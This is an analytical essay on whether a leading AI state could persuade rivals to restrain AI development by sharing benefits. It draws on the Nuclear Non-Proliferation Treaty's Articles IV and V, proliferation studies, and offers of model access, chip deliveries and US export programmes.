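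Free release also weakens the case against paying the follower in cash. Cash deals broke down because the follower fell so far behind that it stopped being a threat, and free release prevents that. In the extension with a limit of two discoveries, paying the follower between about 0.9 and 1.9 a period for its restraint would keep both states in the deal. The follower would receive roughly the cost of the research it gave up, and the leader would still do better than in a race.

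### Using a system without knowing how to build it

The extension treats a freely released discovery as complete knowledge, so the follower competes as well as if it had made the discovery itself. This overstates what the follower gains, because a country that downloads an open-weight model can use it for most purposes but may not know how to train its successor. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) objects to Stafford and Trager's approach on related grounds. It argues that knowledge consists of evidence and a framework for interpreting it, so one party cannot simply hand another an "amount" of it.

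If free release lets the follower use a system without learning how to build it, the follower's threat to race is weaker than in the calculation above. But the follower can already use the older systems, so the leader can only offer the knowledge of how to build them, which helps the follower mainly if it breaks its promise. Sharing that knowledge could still serve as a guarantee that the leader will behave, though a leader worried about proliferation would be unlikely to offer it.

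A leader could instead let a follower use the technology without sharing the know-how. Stafford and Trager mention in a footnote that a leader might compensate a follower with API access, but they do not model this. By the logic of their model, such access would have the same weakness as cash. The gap in know-how would widen with every discovery, the follower's threat would fade, and the leader could eventually switch the service off.

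### Offering newer discoveries

If older discoveries have become freely available, the leader can share newer ones instead. This brings the follower closer to the frontier, and in the worked case a follower only one discovery behind prefers to race. The leader may then have to choose between offering discoveries too old to be worth anything and offering ones new enough to give the follower a reason to break the deal.

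Besides the risk of drawing a follower into a race, Dennis and colleagues warn that more competitors at the frontier could pressure developers to skip safety testing, and that the harm might outweigh the benefits of sharing. They recommend that benefit-sharing plans include monitoring to verify safe development.

Both warnings rely on *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), whose result depends on how hostile the two states are. In its model, each state can deploy a risky technology now, wait until it understands the technology better, or choose a weaker but safer version. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the follower has little chance of winning, the follower holds back, and helping it catch up makes a shared disaster more likely. But if hostility is high and the follower is fairly capable, it already cuts corners because it is behind, so helping it catch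 up makes a disaster less likely.

Other research is mixed. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. A summary by Emery-Xu adds that states may drastically reduce safety to win if they learn they are close in capability. That is a reason to keep some distance between leader and follower.

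*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support to the opposite view. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster and paid more immediately but increasingly put their own payoffs at risk. People chose the unsafe option more often when they were falling behind and less often when they were ahead. They also tended to choose it after their opponent had. These patterns come from exploratory analysis. The participants were also individuals who risked only their own payoffs, so the results are weak evidence of how a government would treat a danger to everyone.

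A deal that holds the gap constant avoids some of these dangers, since the follower neither catches up nor falls further behind. But if the leader switches to offering newer discoveries because the old ones have become free, the gap would change, at least during the switch. If the follower is moderately hostile and had been content to wait, this could start the race that the payment was supposed to prevent. If the follower is capable and very hostile, *Safety Not Guaranteed* suggests that narrowing the gap could reduce the shared risk, but the follower would also be better placed to win, and in the worked case it would not keep its promise.

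## What Article IV of the nuclear treaty promises, and what it bought

If an AI leader promises particular discoveries or models, they may be freely available by the time it delivers them. Article IV of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty avoids this problem by promising peaceful nuclear technology without specifying which technology. Its two paragraphs therefore cover reactors that nobody had designed when the treaty opened for signature in July 1968.

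### A right and a duty

The first paragraph of Article IV, in the text UNODA publishes, says that nothing in the treaty affects the "inalienable right" of all parties to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, provided they keep their promises not to spread or acquire nuclear weapons. The wording implies that states already had this right. The paragraph requires nothing of suppliers, and a country with no reactors or nuclear engineers is no closer to having them after it signs the treaty.

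The second paragraph requires all parties to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" and gives them the right to take part in it. Parties able to help must also contribute to the further development of nuclear energy's applications, especially in countries without nuclear weapons, and must consider the needs of developing areas.

The article specifies no reactor type, quantity, price or delivery date. It has no end date of its own, so it lasts as long as the treaty. Because it covers "further development", a country that joined in 1970 could ask for help half a century later with equipment invented in the meantime. The preamble adds that all parties should have the peaceful benefits of any technological by-products of weapons research.

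This vagueness protects the recipients, because the treaty is very hard to amend. Under Article VIII, an amendment needs the votes of a majority of the parties, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party on the IAEA's governing board, and it binds only the states that ratify it. If the drafters had listed the equipment available in 1968, a single nuclear-weapon state could have blocked any update to the list.

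But the vagueness also protects the suppliers, because the treaty contains no test of what exchange is "possible" and no procedure for deciding. A country that asks for an enrichment plant and gets a research reactor would struggle to prove that anyone had broken a promise.

### Why nuclear help kept its value

A nuclear power station lasts for decades. American regulators initially license reactors for 40 years and can extend the licence by 20 years at a time. Most reactors need fresh fuel every year or two, as well as spare parts and trained staff. A country that bought a reactor in 1975 could therefore still depend on foreign suppliers in 2005, and each new reactor gave it another reason to stay on good terms with them.

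Suppose the value of this help to a recipient halved every thirty years, an invented but not outlandish figure. At a 5% discount rate, the help would need to start at only about 1.5 times the yearly cost of restraint to justify a permanent promise. A benefit that falls fivefold each year would need to start at 33 times the cost. If the benefit started at 20 times the cost, a follower that was free to leave would stay for about 130 years with the slower decline, compared with 1.9 years with the faster one.

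Doing without foreign help also remained expensive. Most power reactors run on enriched uranium, which has a raised share of the isotope that splits easily, and the same kind of plant that enriches it can also make material for a bomb. Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, describes how hard such plants are to build. A gas centrifuge contains large metal cylinders that spin at about 300 metres a second, and inexperienced engineers often struggle to keep them from spinning out of control and crashing. From 1981 to 1991, Iraq failed at several enrichment methods before settling on another. It spent many billions of dollars on its weapons effort without getting a bomb.

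Much of the necessary knowledge is practical and hard to write down. When China supplied Pakistan with enrichment technology in the early 1980s, Chinese technicians stayed until the plant was fully working. By contrast, anyone with suitable chips can run an open-weight AI model without such help.

Officials in the 1960s worried that nuclear weapons would get cheaper. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at Longview Philanthropy, recounts in the magazine Asterisk a 1963 forecast by Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary. Eight more states might have the bomb by 1973, McNamara thought, and many others soon after, as the cost of acquiring it fell by "a factor of two to five". Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a fixed AI capability has fallen by at least that much in a single year.

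Nuclear help lasted, but not every member necessarily wanted it. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Grand Nuclear Bargain* (2000), diplomats from 187 countries attended that year's conference to review the treaty. A 2004 UN report that Stafford and Trager quote counted almost 60 states with power or research reactors running or under construction. For most other members, peaceful nuclear technology meant smaller things, such as IAEA help with radiotherapy or crop research. This help was useful, but it was unlikely to restrain a government that badly wanted a bomb.

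### The promise that expired

Article V makes a much more specific promise. States without nuclear weapons would give up making peaceful nuclear explosives, and in exchange they would receive the benefits of explosions that the nuclear powers carried out for them. In the 1960s, American and Soviet engineers hoped to use such explosions to dig canals and harbours and to release underground gas. A device that can dig a harbour can also destroy a city, so the treaty bans states without nuclear weapons from making nuclear explosives for either purpose.

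The drafters set terms for peaceful nuclear explosions that they left out of Article IV. Suppliers would provide the explosions without discrimination and under international observation, charging as little as possible for the explosive devices and nothing for the research behind them. An international body with adequate representation of states without nuclear weapons would arrange the work, and talks on the details would begin as soon as possible.

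Almost nothing came of Article V's promise to share the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions. The United States ended its programme in 1977, after its tests had produced radioactive gas that no one wanted to buy and fallout from cratering explosions had made large excavations hard to defend. The Soviet Union used more than a hundred nuclear explosions for economic purposes at home, the last in 1988. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would prohibit all nuclear explosions, including peaceful ones, but it has still not entered into force. In 2000 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed to interpret Article V in light of that ban, which left the article with little practical effect.

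Article V is therefore a real case in which the benefit disappeared but the promise given for it stayed in force. No state left the treaty over this, probably because the restraint stopped being a burden for the same reason that the benefit lost its value. Once nobody wanted to dig harbours with nuclear explosions, a ban on making the explosives required almost no sacrifice.

Article V is reassuring only about technologies that turn out to be useless. An outdated AI model would lose its value as an incentive for restraint while it was still useful, and the more powerful systems that the follower had promised not to build might be more attractive than ever.

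### Twenty-five years, then for ever

The United States and the Soviet Union first proposed a treaty of unlimited duration. Several states with advanced civilian industries, including Italy and West Germany, objected. They did not want to give up an option for ever without knowing how nuclear technology, their alliances or the behaviour of the nuclear powers would develop. The superpowers gave way, and the final text set an initial term of 25 years.

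The compromise in Article X gave the doubters less than it might seem. At the end of the term, a conference would decide by majority whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods, but it could not end the treaty. A state in the minority would have to accept the decision or withdraw, and disappointment with the promised technology would hardly count as the extraordinary events that withdrawal requires.

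In 2001, the political scientist Barbara Koremenos used the treaty to explain why states limit the duration of their agreements. In her account, states may expect to gain from cooperating but be unsure how the gains will be divided. A fixed term lets them see how the agreement works and then renegotiate, which reduces the risk that one of them will be stuck with a bad share permanently. It is therefore more useful when the division of gains is more uncertain and renegotiation is easier.

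This fits the nuclear case fairly well. In 1968 nobody knew how much civilian nuclear power would be worth, how intrusive inspections would be or whether more countries would build the bomb. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968) entered into force on 5 March 1970, so the members had 25 years of experience to go on when the conference decided on 11 May 1995 to continue it indefinitely.

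The 1995 decision on extending the treaty affected bargaining power as well as uncertainty, because the states without nuclear weapons could trade their consent for concessions. Indonesia and several others proposed rolling periods of 25 years, which would have let them bargain again at each renewal. The conference instead extended the treaty indefinitely, but it also adopted a stronger review process, a set of disarmament goals that included a test ban by 1996, and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. After that, the states without nuclear weapons could still complain at review conferences every five years, but they could no longer threaten to withhold renewal if their complaints were not addressed.

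A 25-year trial would be far too long for an offer of fixed AI capability. If the capability's value fell fivefold each year, by the first five-yearly review it would be worth about one three-thousandth of its original value. One trial also wouldn't settle much, because each new generation of AI models could change how much a follower gains from the agreement and how much it gives up. States learned slowly about the nuclear industry, but that industry also changed slowly.

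### Was it a trade?

Diplomats often describe the treaty as having three equal pillars: nonproliferation, disarmament and peaceful nuclear technology. Nuclear Policy 101 (2021), a teaching text, calls this view diplomatically convenient but misleading. Experts in the late 1950s worried mainly about American plans to share control of nuclear weapons with West Germany and other NATO allies. According to the text, the negotiations were driven by a wish to prevent such transfers and the wars they might start, not by peaceful technology.

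The historian Dane Swango goes further and denies that the treaty was meant to exchange civilian technology for restraint. According to Stafford and Trager, he argues that when the United States joined the treaty, it did not consider itself committed to helping states that renounced nuclear weapons, and it was willing to share nuclear technology with some states that stayed outside. If some states could get the technology without joining, it is hard to call it a reward for joining.

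Stafford and Trager reply that by the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to prohibit the transfer of nuclear weapons, but many other states objected to a permanent division between states with the bomb and states without it. Some of the objectors were on a 1958 American intelligence list of countries that could build a bomb within a decade. The objectors insisted on guaranteed access to peaceful nuclear technology, and from the second half of 1967 the superpowers revised the text to include it. The UN General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968. Swango himself writes that non-aligned states and the superpowers' own allies said they could not join unless they received something in exchange.

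These accounts can be reconciled, because Swango's evidence concerns what the United States intended to do, while Stafford and Trager's concerns what other governments demanded. A government can insist on a clause that its partner signs with little intention of acting on it. The drafting history is good evidence that the promise mattered to the states asked for restraint, but weaker evidence that they received anything in return.

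We can only tell whether they did by comparing members with outsiders. The text of Article III did little to distinguish the two. Suppliers could export nuclear material to any state without nuclear weapons, member or not, as long as the material was under inspection. A member had to accept inspection of all its peaceful nuclear activities, while suppliers generally required an outsider to accept inspection only of what they sold it. An outsider could therefore buy a reactor and keep the rest of its programme private.

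India's nuclear test in May 1974 changed this. Stafford and Trager cite the political scientist Rebecca Davis Gibbons, who found in 2020 that most major suppliers afterwards made their help conditional on joining nonproliferation agreements, and that the prospect of civilian technology persuaded some states, including Indonesia, Japan and Egypt, to join the treaty. Robichaud writes that membership rose from 46 to 91 countries by the 1975 review conference. But many of those states would have had other reasons to join, and conditions introduced only after May 1974 can explain at most the last part of the rise.

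So Article IV's promise of nuclear help gave states a reason to join the treaty mainly once suppliers' export policies denied that help to outsiders. Gibbons also warns that the regime would weaken if less demanding suppliers offered better technology or easier terms. Egypt, for instance, has turned to Russia for reactors without accepting the IAEA's strictest inspections. An AI leader would face the same difficulty whenever another developer offered a similar model without asking for restraint.

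### Did the help spread the bomb?

Even if nuclear help persuaded states to sign, it may also have made them better able to build weapons. Several researchers have tested this statistically.

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) analyses more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in them, especially if they also faced a security threat. This held even for help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors. Fuhrmann concludes that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist.

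Kroenig examined a narrower kind of help, more directly related to building weapons. He counted a country as a recipient of "sensitive" assistance if a capable supplier had ever helped it design a bomb, given it a significant amount of weapons-grade material or helped it build a plant that could make such material. He excluded ordinary power reactors, research reactors, fuel services and scientific exchanges. Of the 156 countries in his data, which cover 1945 to 2000, twelve received sensitive assistance. Three of those (China, Israel and Pakistan) were among the nine that acquired nuclear weapons in the period.

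The table shows how much several factors changed a country's risk of acquiring nuclear weapons in a given year. The figures for allies follow from Kroenig's published coefficients.

| Factor | All 156 countries | 18 countries with weapons programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Has received sensitive assistance | +711% | +338% |
| Has substantial industrial capacity | +2,986% | +2,546% |
| Has a nuclear-armed ally | −83% (weak evidence) | −56% (not statistically significant) |

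A rise of 711% means that the risk was about eight times as high. But countries that want a bomb may be the ones that look for this kind of help, so their ambition could explain both the help and the weapon. Kroenig tried to account for this by comparing recipients with countries that had similar incomes, industries, rivals and alliances but had received no such help, and the estimated effect grew to more than 1,200%. However, nobody can match countries on how badly their leaders want a bomb. The comparison among countries that already had weapons programmes comes closer, and there the effect was about half as large. All these estimates depend on very few cases, although removing China, Israel or Pakistan from the data one at a time did not change the main finding.

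Kroenig's results are also a poor guide to Article IV, because most of the help he counted came from countries outside the treaty. Of his twelve recipients, only Iraq and Brazil got their first sensitive assistance from a country that was a member at the time. The Soviet Union helped China, and France helped Israel, a decade before the treaty existed. The rest got their first assistance from France or China, which did not join until 1992, or from Pakistan, which has never joined.

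Help from the IAEA is closer to what Article IV promises. The agency runs a technical cooperation programme that shares peaceful nuclear technology with its members. Brown and Kaplow (2014) found that this programme increased the probability that nuclear weapons would spread, according to Gartzke and Kroenig's introduction to the journal issue in which the study appeared. This finding is uncomfortable because the agency also inspects nuclear facilities to prevent the spread of weapons.

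But Fuhrmann also found, as Stafford and Trager note, that joining the treaty reduced the chance that a state would start a weapons programme. Membership can lower a country's risk while the help it receives raises it. To use invented figures, if membership halved the risk and the help then raised it by half, a state that joined to get the help would have three quarters of its original risk, and the bargain would still be worth making. If the help doubled the risk, it would cancel the gain from membership.

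None of these studies measures that combined effect. Measuring it would require knowing which states joined only because of the help and what they would have done without it. States that never wanted nuclear weapons had little reason to stay out of the treaty, so membership may partly reflect a lack of interest in the bomb. The evidence supports the modest conclusion that peaceful nuclear help persuaded some states to sign and made weapons easier to build for states that later wanted them.

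### How suppliers narrowed the promise

India never joined the treaty, so it had no claim under Article IV. But it did have a supply contract, and what happened to it is a warning about supply promises in general.

Under a 1963 agreement, an American company built two reactors at Tarapur, north of Mumbai, and the United States agreed to supply them with enriched uranium for thirty years. This was much more definite than Article IV because it specified the product, the buyer and the term. The plutonium for India's 1974 nuclear test came from a different reactor, supplied by Canada, but the test still turned many members of the US Congress against nuclear exports to countries that did not accept full inspection.

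In 1978 Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which required states without nuclear weapons to accept international inspection of all their nuclear activities if they wanted American nuclear exports. After a grace period, the requirement applied to existing customers too. India refused, and argued that the United States could not change a signed agreement by passing a law. In 1980 President Carter approved further fuel shipments to Tarapur, the House of Representatives voted to stop them, and the Senate let them go ahead by two votes. Two years later the governments agreed that France would supply the fuel instead.

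The reactors' need for fuel had kept American help valuable for decades, but it also let the United States demand more once India depended on that help. India avoided the worst of this because another country could make the same fuel. A follower that relied on a single AI provider might not find a substitute, though it would have plenty for older capabilities.

The 1978 law did strengthen the treaty in one way, by removing an advantage of staying outside it, and other major suppliers adopted the same requirement in 1992. But in 2008 they exempted India, which had by then tested nuclear weapons openly, and allowed it to buy civilian nuclear technology while keeping its arsenal. A member that had given up the bomb to get such technology could reasonably question what it had gained.

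Suppliers have also narrowed what the treaty promises its members. The treaty allows enrichment for peaceful purposes, because it does not ban the process, but suppliers have been reluctant to help with it. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* describes the traditional American position as deliberately ambiguous, neither denying nor acknowledging that Article IV includes a right to make nuclear fuel.

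South Korea, a member with a large nuclear industry, ran into this when its 1974 supply agreement with the United States approached its end. NTI, an American nuclear security organisation, reports that South Korea wanted to use American-supplied materials and technology in its own enrichment and reprocessing programme (reprocessing separates plutonium from used fuel). The United States wanted to keep the existing terms, and the two governments postponed the negotiations. South Korea was arguing that its entitlement should grow with its abilities, but those growing abilities were the supplier's reason for caution. By contrast, the United Arab Emirates gave up both enrichment and reprocessing in its 2009 agreement with the United States.

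If a treaty lists the goods to be supplied, the recipient risks those goods becoming obsolete. An open-ended promise lets the recipient ask for the newest technology, but the supplier decides how much of it is "possible" to share and is likely to be least generous with the most valuable technology.

### Why else states held back

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy's advisers feared. Robichaud gives several explanations for this besides the bargain. The United States protected allies in Europe and Asia that did not build their own nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union suppressed the nuclear ambitions of its Warsaw Pact allies. Export controls made weapons programmes slower and more expensive. States that went ahead anyway risked sanctions or military attack, as when Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Robichaud thinks a shared norm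 against acquiring nuclear weapons may have mattered more than any of these.

Statistical evidence supports the role of alliances. According to Gartzke and Kroenig, Bleek and Lorber found in 2014 that security guarantees reduce the incentive to build nuclear weapons, which agrees with the weaker result for allies in Kroenig's own data. A guarantee removes part of the reason a government that fears invasion wants the bomb, which cheap reactor fuel does not do.

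Cost and ability also explain a good deal. According to the 2004 UN report, at least 40 states could have built nuclear weapons at fairly short notice. The treaty had about 190 members by then, so most of them had given up weapons they could not have built soon anyway. Their promises required little sacrifice, so they don't show how much Article IV could persuade a capable state to give up.

Individual cases are hard to interpret. Stafford and Trager name Egypt and Ukraine as countries that civilian nuclear help seems to have persuaded to forgo the bomb. But Kroenig writes that Egypt wanted weapons and failed to get them because the Soviet Union and China refused to help, though he also lists French help to Egypt from 1980 as sensitive assistance. Robichaud writes that Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on its territory in return for economic and security assistance. In both countries, civilian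 nuclear technology was at most one consideration among several.

Japan and West Germany had the industry to build nuclear weapons, wanted civilian nuclear power and lived under American protection. Any of these facts could explain part of their behaviour, and nobody can know what they would have done without Article IV. But the nuclear bargain never had to rely on access to technology alone. An AI agreement that offered only access to models would rely on that access much more heavily.

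### An Article IV for AI

An AI clause as broad as Article IV would protect each party's right to develop and use AI below the agreed level. It would also commit the leader to the fullest possible exchange of models, chips and know-how, including kinds that do not exist yet, so the follower would not be tied to one ageing model. But the clause would not be enough to make what the follower receives keep its value, because the line between what states may and may not share is in a different place for AI than for nuclear technology.

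Nuclear suppliers can share much of their civilian technology without sharing the means to make a bomb. Power reactors can run on uranium enriched to around 5%, while weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90%, so a supplier can provide its newest reactor and the fuel for it while withholding the enrichment plant. AI has no equally clear boundary. Robichaud points out that experts have not agreed which AI activities are unsafe, and that separating military from peaceful uses would not be enough, since a powerful civilian system could also be dangerous.

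Suppose the parties set a boundary at some level of capability anyway. If the leader shared only systems below that level, those systems would all eventually become cheap or free, as long as developers somewhere kept making progress. The clause would be formally open-ended, but the leader would soon have nothing valuable left to offer under it. To keep its value, the promise would have to cover the use of systems above that level, which the followers had agreed not to build.

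Article V of the nuclear treaty is the precedent for this. Under it, the leaders were to share the benefits of a device the followers had renounced, without handing over the device or the knowledge of how to make it. The drafters evidently thought this promise needed rules on price, observation and equal treatment, and an international body to carry it out. An AI clause would need at least as much detail, because a follower cannot make for itself what the leader withholds.

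Article V's pricing rule would be especially awkward for AI. Research and training account for much of the cost of an advanced model, so a price that excluded them would cover little more than the chips and electricity needed to run it. Followers would get an excellent bargain, but the companies that paid for the research would expect their governments to make up the difference.

The clause would also have to give members something that outsiders could not get, as nuclear suppliers began to do after 1974, and define how to measure what the leader owed each year. Article IV's promise of "the fullest possible exchange" worked tolerably for reactors because a design was still useful five years late. An AI model would be almost worthless by then, so a leader could fully honour the same wording at its own pace and still deliver almost no benefit.

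## Paying with continued access to new models and chips

A leader can keep its offer from becoming outdated by promising the follower whatever model is newest, rather than a particular one, for as long as the follower holds back. The follower would get each better model on the same day as the leader's own customers.

### Staying one lag ahead

This promise is worth the difference in value between the newest model and the best one the follower could use without it. Epoch AI estimates that free open-weight models trail the frontier by four months. If that gap holds and each year of progress makes AI worth another 100 a year to the follower, the newest model is always worth about 33 a year more than the best free one.

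In the earlier example, a one-off gift of a new model was worth only 33 to the follower, too little to make up for a permanent restraint through which it loses the equivalent of 100 today. Renewed access brings 33 every year, which is worth about 667 today at a 5% discount rate, so the follower would sign. It would also stay in the agreement, because each year's benefit exceeds the 5 it loses that year through the restraint.

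The benefit doesn't have to shrink over time, but the follower's four-month lag limits its size. Even free, unlimited use of the leader's newest model would give the follower only the benefit of those four months of progress.

| How far free models trail the frontier | Yearly benefit if a year's progress is worth 100 | How much a year's progress must be worth to cover a restraint costing 5 |
|---|---|---|
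| 2 months | 17 | 30 |
| 4 months | 33 | 15 |
| 7 months | 58 | 9 |
| 12 months | 100 | 5 |

The leader does not control this lag. If a single other developer published equivalent models two months sooner, the leader's offer would be worth half as much to every follower.

Progress is also worth more to some users than to others. A clinic may gain nothing from the next model, however long the lag, while a cyber-defence agency may gain more than the table indicates. If the agency uses a new model to find and repair flaws in its country's networks, the repairs remain when attackers get an equivalent model four months later. But states that want AI for security also tend to lose more by holding back. If such a state loses 40 a year through restraint, a lead worth 33 can't make up for it, and the leader has nothing newer to offer.

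Many followers could also buy the newest models. A Taiwanese report, 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026), recounts a Financial Times story from that July about sales to Chinese companies. OpenAI and Google confirmed that they supplied advanced AI services to the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as linked to the Chinese military, but American export rules covered mainland China and not Singapore. American rules did block direct access to a few of the newest models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos.

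A promise that followers may buy new models at the ordinary price is therefore worth very little. To make the promise worth lasting restraint, the leader would have to subsidize the purchases or refuse to sell to states outside the agreement. The subsidy would cost the leader more each year, because the best models are getting more expensive to use. Dennis and colleagues would probably count a refusal to sell as coercion.

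Renewed access also works only while the leader keeps developing AI. If the leader halted too, it would have no new models to share, and developers outside the agreement would start to catch up, which takes twelve months in Gan's example. So renewed access could give followers a reason to hold back while the leader continues, but it could not sustain the worldwide halt that Scher and colleagues propose.

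### Paying in chips

Chips stay useful for longer than a lead in models lasts. Large cloud companies generally write off their servers over five or six years. A leader could therefore offer regular deliveries of chips in exchange for restraint, and the follower would depend on the leader for replacements, spare parts and software updates.

Suppose a follower receives 20,000 chips a year and each lasts five years, so it has 100,000 at any time. If the leader stops deliveries, the follower has 80,000 in the first year, 60,000 in the second and none from the fifth year on. At a 5% discount rate, the follower loses 91% as much value from this gradual decline as it would from losing every chip at once. At a 20% rate, it still loses 72% as much. The threat to stop deliveries is therefore strong, provided the follower can't buy chips elsewhere. If another supplier restored the full stock from the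 fourth year, the loss at the 5% rate would fall from 91% to about 5%.

The threat is much weaker against a follower that wants to build a forbidden system quickly. In the first two years, the follower would lose only 30% of the computing power it would otherwise have had. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given result to a third each year, a training run that needed all 100,000 chips at the time of the break would need about 11,000 two years later, when the follower would still have 60,000.

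A supplier has few ways to get exported chips back. It can refuse to repair them or update their software, but the chips are in another country, and the owner can keep using them. O'Keefe mentions hardware mechanisms that could stop exported chips from being used for certain risky purposes, but considers them a more speculative tool.

In November 2026 the United States tried to extend its control over chips it had already allowed to be exported. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, issued a rule about data centres anywhere in the world that rent out computing power to companies based in China and other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule applies above a threshold of roughly the combined performance of 760 H100s. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed abroad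 can need a new American authorisation if their owner starts using them in this way.

The penalty shows the limits of that control, since the United States can threaten to withhold future chips but has no practical way to take back chips already delivered. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

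A leader could retain more control by keeping the chips in its own data centres and reserving computing power there for the follower, which could run models but not train them. This would be safer for the leader, but the leader could also easily withdraw access, so a follower would reasonably value it less than chips of its own.

### Chips for Peace

O'Keefe's proposal combines continued access with the threat of losing it. Members would regulate their own frontier AI under common safety standards, share the benefits of safe systems, and coordinate export controls so that outsiders could not undercut the standards or the benefit sharing.

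The states that gain most from AI would have to contribute to programmes for other members, especially those in the Global South. Recipients could choose from benefits such as subsidised use of frontier models, help in adapting them to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running them, support for domestic expertise, and cash. O'Keefe wants the recipients to take the lead in deciding what would make the agreement attractive, since their needs differ.

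In return, O'Keefe asks members to develop frontier AI only if they meet standards aimed narrowly at global catastrophes. Models without dangerous capabilities would fall outside the agreement. Most followers may give up little by accepting these limits, so even a lead of a few months might be enough to compensate them. The proposal therefore only weakly supports the idea that access could persuade a state to give up advanced AI altogether.

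A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion, which would cut it off from frontier chips and models. O'Keefe bases this threat on the supply chain for advanced chips, to which the United States and its allies contributed more than 90% of the value in 2024. He also warns that a recipient might leave and keep the chips or model weights it had received, and that China might offer help with fewer conditions. If China built an independent chip industry, the pact would be "seriously weakened" unless China joined.

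O'Keefe says less about how followers could hold the leader to its side of the deal. He suggests that members might eventually agree on procedures to check "the unilateral impulses of more powerful member states", but notes that funding has been a persistent problem in arms control and that states may be no more generous in future.

Other advocates of strategic benefit sharing have examined more closely how a leader could make its promises credible. It could first build a record of keeping smaller promises, proceed in steps that either side can reverse, or deposit something valuable with a third party and forfeit it if it reneges. Some of these advocates also distinguish sharing benefits from sharing power. Access to a model is a benefit that the leader can switch off, whereas a vote on how the leader develops and deploys its most advanced systems is a share of its power. A state that gave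 up its own AI programme might well insist on such a vote. None of these measures would bind a leader so far ahead that it could break its promises without consequences.

These advocates have also suggested offering models one to three generations older than the leader's best, to reduce the danger of misuse. These older models would be worth something only if the leader's best models were secret and far ahead of anything on the market.

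### What governments have offered so far

None of the main arrangements of 2025 and 2026, in its published terms, requires a state to give up developing AI.

| Arrangement | What the buyer gets | Main conditions | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US diffusion rule | Advanced chips, with limits that depend on the country | Security rules; a larger quota for governments that aligned their export controls with American ones | Issued January 2025, dropped that May, formally rescinded November 2026 |
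| Gulf chip agreements | Up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or the equivalent, for each of two companies | Security and reporting | A fixed quantity, with no announced supply term |
| American AI exports programme | The chance to buy packages of chips, models and services | Mostly on the American sellers | A standing list, with no guaranteed supply |
| Restricted cyber-capable models | Use by selected institutions | American approval | At the US government's discretion |

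The Biden administration's diffusion rule came closest to an inducement. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how the rule divided the world into close American allies, which faced almost no restrictions, countries under an arms embargo, which were already barred from buying the chips, and a large middle group. Under the plan, a country in the middle group could normally buy up to 50,000 advanced chips, or twice as many if its government signed an agreement with the United States on export controls, clean energy and technology security. This offered chips in exchange for a change in policy, but the policy concerned where the technology might go next, and the buyer could still train any models it liked.

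The offer did not last long enough to test. After industry and American allies protested, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Governments hoping to negotiate for the larger quota had about four months to do so.

The Gulf agreements concern particular companies. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised chip sales to G42, in the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, in Saudi Arabia. Both companies develop their own AI models, and the chips should help them develop more. The American worry was about relative computing power. In July 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation, had recommended that the United States keep working with both countries on secure data centres, with safeguards to ensure that neither overtook it in computing power (CNAS, 2025).

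CNAS also recommended giving partners access to useful AI applications to reduce their demand for frontier computing power of their own. This is a gentler way to get restraint, because the partner has less reason to build but makes no promise not to. If it changed its mind, it could start building without breaching an agreement.

Buyers may value political standing as well as hardware. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) reports that Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led AI framework within 48 hours of each other in January 2026.

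The American AI exports programme is the largest of these efforts. In April 2026 the US government invited groups of companies to put together complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security and software applications for American diplomats to promote abroad. The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) counted 78 applications to join. Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026) reports that the government chose the first 33 groups in November, when it was calling the technology "Super Intelligence", and planned to take applications for single deals from the end of that month.

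International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets conditions mainly for the sellers. For instance, American content should normally make up at least 51% of the hardware's value, and no consortium member may be controlled by a country such as China. The buyer makes no promise about its own research. In exceptional cases, a company from the buyer's country may even supply the models for a package sold there, which would support a domestic AI industry.

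The programme may give selected groups faster reviews of their export licences and introductions to foreign officials, but the government does not promise to approve a licence or provide finance. *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) urges the administration to use the programme as economic statecraft and not just to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. This criticism resembles the redundancy problem that Dennis and colleagues raised about benefit sharing. A state has little reason to make concessions for a sale that the seller already wants.

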